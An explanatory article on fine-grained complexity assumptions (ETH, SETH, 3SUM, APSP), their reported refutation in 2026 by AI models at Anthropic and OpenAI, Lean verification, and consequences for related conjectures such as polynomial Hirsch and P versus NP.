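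With *n* variables there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. The best algorithm before October 2026 took about 1.307<sup>*n*</sup> steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of 10³⁰, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with *n*.

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It holds that, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case. The strong version (SETH) concerns *k*-SAT, in which clauses may have up to *k* entries. It holds that the possible saving over trying every combination shrinks toward nothing as *k* grows. More precisely, for every *ε* above zero there is a *k* for which no algorithm solves *k*-SAT in 2<sup>(1−*ε*)*n*</sup> steps. SETH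 implies ETH, so refuting ETH also refutes SETH.

Two other assumptions concern problems that computers can already solve fairly quickly. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. The assumptions are that no algorithm can lower either exponent by any fixed amount.

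### How firmly experts believed the assumptions

In his published estimates, Ryan Williams considered ETH likely true but SETH likely false. Fortnow was more confident in hardness generally, and wrote in 2018 that the 20% Williams allowed for P = NP was nearly 20% too high. He added that the field had seen surprising proofs since the early 1990s, but that "the theorems themselves surprised no one". In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), he conceded that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future.

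Around 2024, Gasarch wrote down why he believed ETH and the hypotheses about 3SUM and shortest paths (APSP). He published his reasons in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), after the refutations. His main reason was that many people had tried to find faster algorithms and failed. He found the case for P ≠ NP more compelling because a fast algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in the huge class NP. He regretted that no theorem of that kind supported the other three.

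The failed attempts were still much better evidence than the old record for 4×4 matrices. Decades of work on 3SUM and shortest paths had reduced the textbook running times only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of *n*. In *CSE 599I Course Notes*, Beame (2024) makes a similar case for satisfiability, where more than 50 years of work had barely improved on brute force in the worst case.

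There was also a hint that the 3SUM hypothesis might be false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, recall that about *n* log² *n* well-chosen comparisons are enough to settle 3SUM, ignoring the work of choosing them. Researchers knew of no comparable shortcut for satisfiability, so ETH looked safer than the 3SUM hypothesis, but it was refuted only a few weeks later.

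### Smaller exponents for 3SUM and shortest paths

Alman and Vassilevska Williams present algorithms that solve 3SUM in about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps and shortest paths in about *n*<sup>2.9995</sup>, when the inputs are whole numbers of moderate size. Both algorithms use the same new method of multiplying matrices.

Known reductions turn the two problems into one about a network with two large groups of points and one small group. Given a list of pairs, each with one point from each large group, the task is to determine which pairs have a common neighbour in the small group. This amounts to computing only *N*²/√*D* of the *N*² entries in the product of an *N*×*D* matrix and a *D*×*N* matrix, where *D* is far smaller than *N*. If *D* is 10,000, that is one entry in 100.

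Computing each wanted entry separately takes about *N*²√*D* steps, and computing the whole product with fast matrix multiplication takes slightly more than *N*². The new method takes about *N*²/*D*<sup>0.063</sup> steps, which is less than the time needed to write down the full product.

The method modifies an algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Like Strassen's, it repeatedly splits a large product into smaller ones, which forms a tree with simple multiplications at its ends. Each entry of the product depends on only some of these ends, so a program can skip every branch that no wanted entry depends on. This saves a lot of work only if the wanted entries mostly depend on the same ends. Coppersmith's algorithm meets this condition because it uses an identity by Arnold Schönhage in which each entry has one end to itself but shares all its others with many entries. As a result,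 *N*²/√*D* wanted entries depend on only about *N*²/*D*<sup>1/18</sup> ends. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

An employee asked an internal Anthropic model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on the hardness of a related problem. The model instead found the algorithm, which solves the problem faster than their security assumptions allow, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. The session ran to 16 million output tokens (fragments of text) without human input.

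Anthropic showed the result to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September. They simplified the argument, replaced one of the model's reductions with published ones and extended the method to more problems. The model made the discovery, but it relied on a network of reductions that people had built over many years, mostly to show that problems were hard.

By November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had given a second algorithm for 3SUM that beats *n*². The algorithm extends to the question of whether *k* numbers add up to zero, for every odd *k*. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to improve on the known exponents for four or more numbers.

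The new exponents make almost no practical difference. The saving for 3SUM is a factor of *n*<sup>0.0008</sup>, or less than 2% for a billion numbers. To halve the work, *n* would have to be about 10³⁷⁶ for 3SUM and about 10⁶⁰² for shortest paths. These figures also ignore the constant factors in the new algorithms, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". They expect better exponents because some of the reductions lose half or more of the saving, which hardly mattered when people used them only to prove hardness.

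### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls

OpenAI announced a refutation of ETH on October 26, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's preprint was originally dated October 17, so the two companies' models reached the result at almost the same time.

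Both algorithms count all the combinations that satisfy a formula, where an ordinary solver looks for one. The count for the example above is 5, and a count of zero means that the formula has no solution. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, so the result is stronger than a refutation of ETH required. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the main factor in OpenAI's running time as 2 raised to a constant times

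*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*).

Under ETH, the exponent must be at least *cn* for some fixed *c*. Refuting ETH requires an exponent that becomes an ever smaller share of *n*, and this one does, extremely slowly. The table sets the constant to 1 and uses logarithms to base 2. Its last column gives the share for an exponent of *n*<sup>0.99</sup> for comparison.

| Number of variables, *n* | New exponent as a share of *n* | *n*<sup>0.99</sup> as a share of *n* |
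|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2<sup>256</sup> | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2<sup>4,096</sup> | 0.19 | less than 10⁻¹² |
| 2<sup>65,536</sup> | 0.06 | less than 10⁻¹⁹⁷ |

The actual algorithm starts to help only on even larger formulas. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's own settings to calculate when the algorithm stops trying every combination. The simpler version, in the main text, stops only above 2<sup>10 billion</sup> variables. The faster version, in an appendix, tries every combination for any formula with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The older 1.307<sup>*n*</sup> method is therefore far better on any formula that fits in a computer.

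This also means nobody could have tested the claim by running the program. Only a proof could show that the algorithm eventually beats every exponential, and a specialist's initial doubt was most justified on this point. Simpler proofs soon followed. Fortnow reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted versions that aim for clarity over speed, and he recommends O'Donnell's for understanding the argument. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites another proof from November, which Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass describe as elementary. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams, two of whom had proposed the hypothesis, to study its proof.

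Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that it was safe to assume ETH was "toast", though he had not verified the proof. A week earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he had written that he usually assumes a new proof is wrong until something convinces him otherwise. Proofs from two companies, both with Lean versions, and two simpler proofs were good grounds for an exception.

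### What a Lean proof leaves to people

Lean checks the steps of a proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. For an algorithm, the formal statement has to define what counts as one step. If it allowed operations on numbers of unlimited length in a single step, a program could do an enormous calculation in a few steps, and Lean would accept a theorem that was true but didn't apply to real computers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams avoid this by allowing only numbers whose length grows with the logarithm of the input size.

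*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) distinguishes two ways ETH could fail. There could be one algorithm that runs faster than 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for every *c* once *n* is large enough, or a separate algorithm for each *c* with no known way to combine them. Either would refute the original hypothesis, but only the first gives a single subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT.

Szeider read OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a somewhat weaker running time than the paper's. The weaker running time is enough to refute ETH, but anyone who uses the paper's exact running time still relies on the written proof.

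For 3SUM and shortest paths, people first rewrote the proof. Anthropic then had an internal model translate the main results into Lean, along with every earlier result they depend on. The formal version covers the algorithms for whole numbers but not everything in the paper. For the versions that handle arbitrary real numbers, for example, readers have to follow the written argument. The same company's models found and formalised the result, which doesn't affect the validity of the steps because Lean checks each one regardless of who wrote it, but does give outsiders a reason to read the formal statement.

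Lean also removes the risk that a fallible check will accept some wrong proofs when most candidates are wrong. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's models solved fewer than 10% of the problems they were given for the large release of October 6. The formalised results avoid this risk, but OpenAI's other manuscripts need the usual human scrutiny.

### Which earlier results lost support

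A limit that rested on a refuted assumption is now unsupported, but it may still be true. Whether a faster algorithm now exists depends on the direction of the known reductions.

Problems equivalent to 3SUM or shortest paths, with reductions both ways, now have faster algorithms. One is tree edit distance, which biologists use to compare the folded shapes of RNA molecules. For other problems, such as finding three points on a straight line among *n* points in the plane, researchers knew only that a fast algorithm would also solve 3SUM quickly. The best known method for finding such points still takes about *n*² steps, but there is no longer a 3SUM-based reason to think a faster one is impossible.

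Refuting ETH likewise disproves some claims and only removes the support for others. Fortnow lists the claim that finding the largest clique (a set of points all linked to one another) in a network takes exponential time in the number of points. This is now false, since *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the new algorithms carry over to the Independent Set problem, which is the clique problem with linked and unlinked pairs swapped. SETH had implied that *n*² time is close to optimal for the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to find two perpendicular vectors in a list. That limit is now unsupported, but the refutation does not provide a faster algorithm.

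Many other hard problems are unaffected because translating them into 3-SAT takes too many variables. Some network problems require the chosen points to form one connected piece, and the natural translation then needs about *n* log *n* variables. With that many variables, the exponent in the new running time is roughly *n* × √(log *n*) × log log *n*, which is larger than *n*. Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithm still takes roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps.

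Researchers can also rebuild most of the lost limits on a weaker assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. For 3-SAT, SH amounts to the claim that no algorithm achieves an exponent of *n*<sup>0.99</sup>, or any other fixed power of *n* below 1. The new algorithms are far from achieving such an exponent, as the last column of the table above indicates.

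Brunner and colleagues prove that reductions from 3-SAT carry over to SH with a small loss:

| Problem on a network of *n* points | Exponents that ETH ruled out | Exponents that SH rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring the points with three colours so that linked points differ | Anything that grows more slowly than *n* | *n*<sup>1−*ε*</sup> |
| Finding a round trip through every point of a network drawn without crossings | Anything that grows more slowly than √*n* | *n*<sup>1/2−*ε*</sup> |
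| Mapping one network into another while preserving links | Anything that grows more slowly than *n* log *n* | *n*<sup>1−*ε*</sup> |

Here *ε* can be any fixed number above zero. The third row shows what is lost in the change, since SH can't distinguish bounds that differ only by logarithmic factors. Brunner and colleagues contrast this modest loss with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant", and their table supports them for ETH-based limits.

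SH is safer than ETH because it is a weaker assumption, but the evidence for both is of the same kind. Gasarch suggests replacing the 3SUM hypothesis with a conjecture that no algorithm beats *n*<sup>1.5</sup>, "at least until AI gives" a slightly faster one.

### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Unlike conjectures that algorithms are slow, the one OpenAI refuted on November 24 was the optimistic claim that short paths exist between the corners of a polyhedron. A polyhedron is a shape with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. A cube has six faces, and getting from one corner to any other takes at most three edges. In 1957, Warren Hirsch suggested that the number of edges needed is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, which is 6 − 3 = 3 for the cube. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but many mathematicians still hoped for a weaker bound,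 some fixed power of the number of faces.

A single polyhedron could refute Hirsch's original formula, and a computer could check it. Refuting the weaker, polynomial version required a proof about infinitely many polyhedra, because a large enough power will always cover any single one. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, and Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...*, report the result, and Lean has accepted the proof.

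The conjecture matters for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints. The widely used simplex method walks from corner to corner of a polyhedron. If even the shortest walk can be too long, no rule for choosing the next edge can make the method fast on every problem. The method is still as fast as before on the problems that companies actually solve. OpenAI's release also included an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Huiberts describes the question of whether such an algorithm exists and the Hirsch conjecture as the two big open problems in optimization.

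### P versus NP

P = NP would mean that 3-SAT has an algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*³. The new algorithms are far slower. Fortnow points out that even a subexponential method for every problem in NP would need the exponent in 3-SAT's running time to fall below every fixed power of *n*, while the new exponent is still above *n*<sup>0.99</sup> for large *n*.

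The refutations are still a reason to trust long records of failed attempts somewhat less, and part of the case for P ≠ NP is such a record. Other results from the same weeks went the way experts expected. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another popular hardness assumption, so Gasarch was right about one of his four favourites. In November, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for formulas built from additions and multiplications. P ≠ NP itself remains open.
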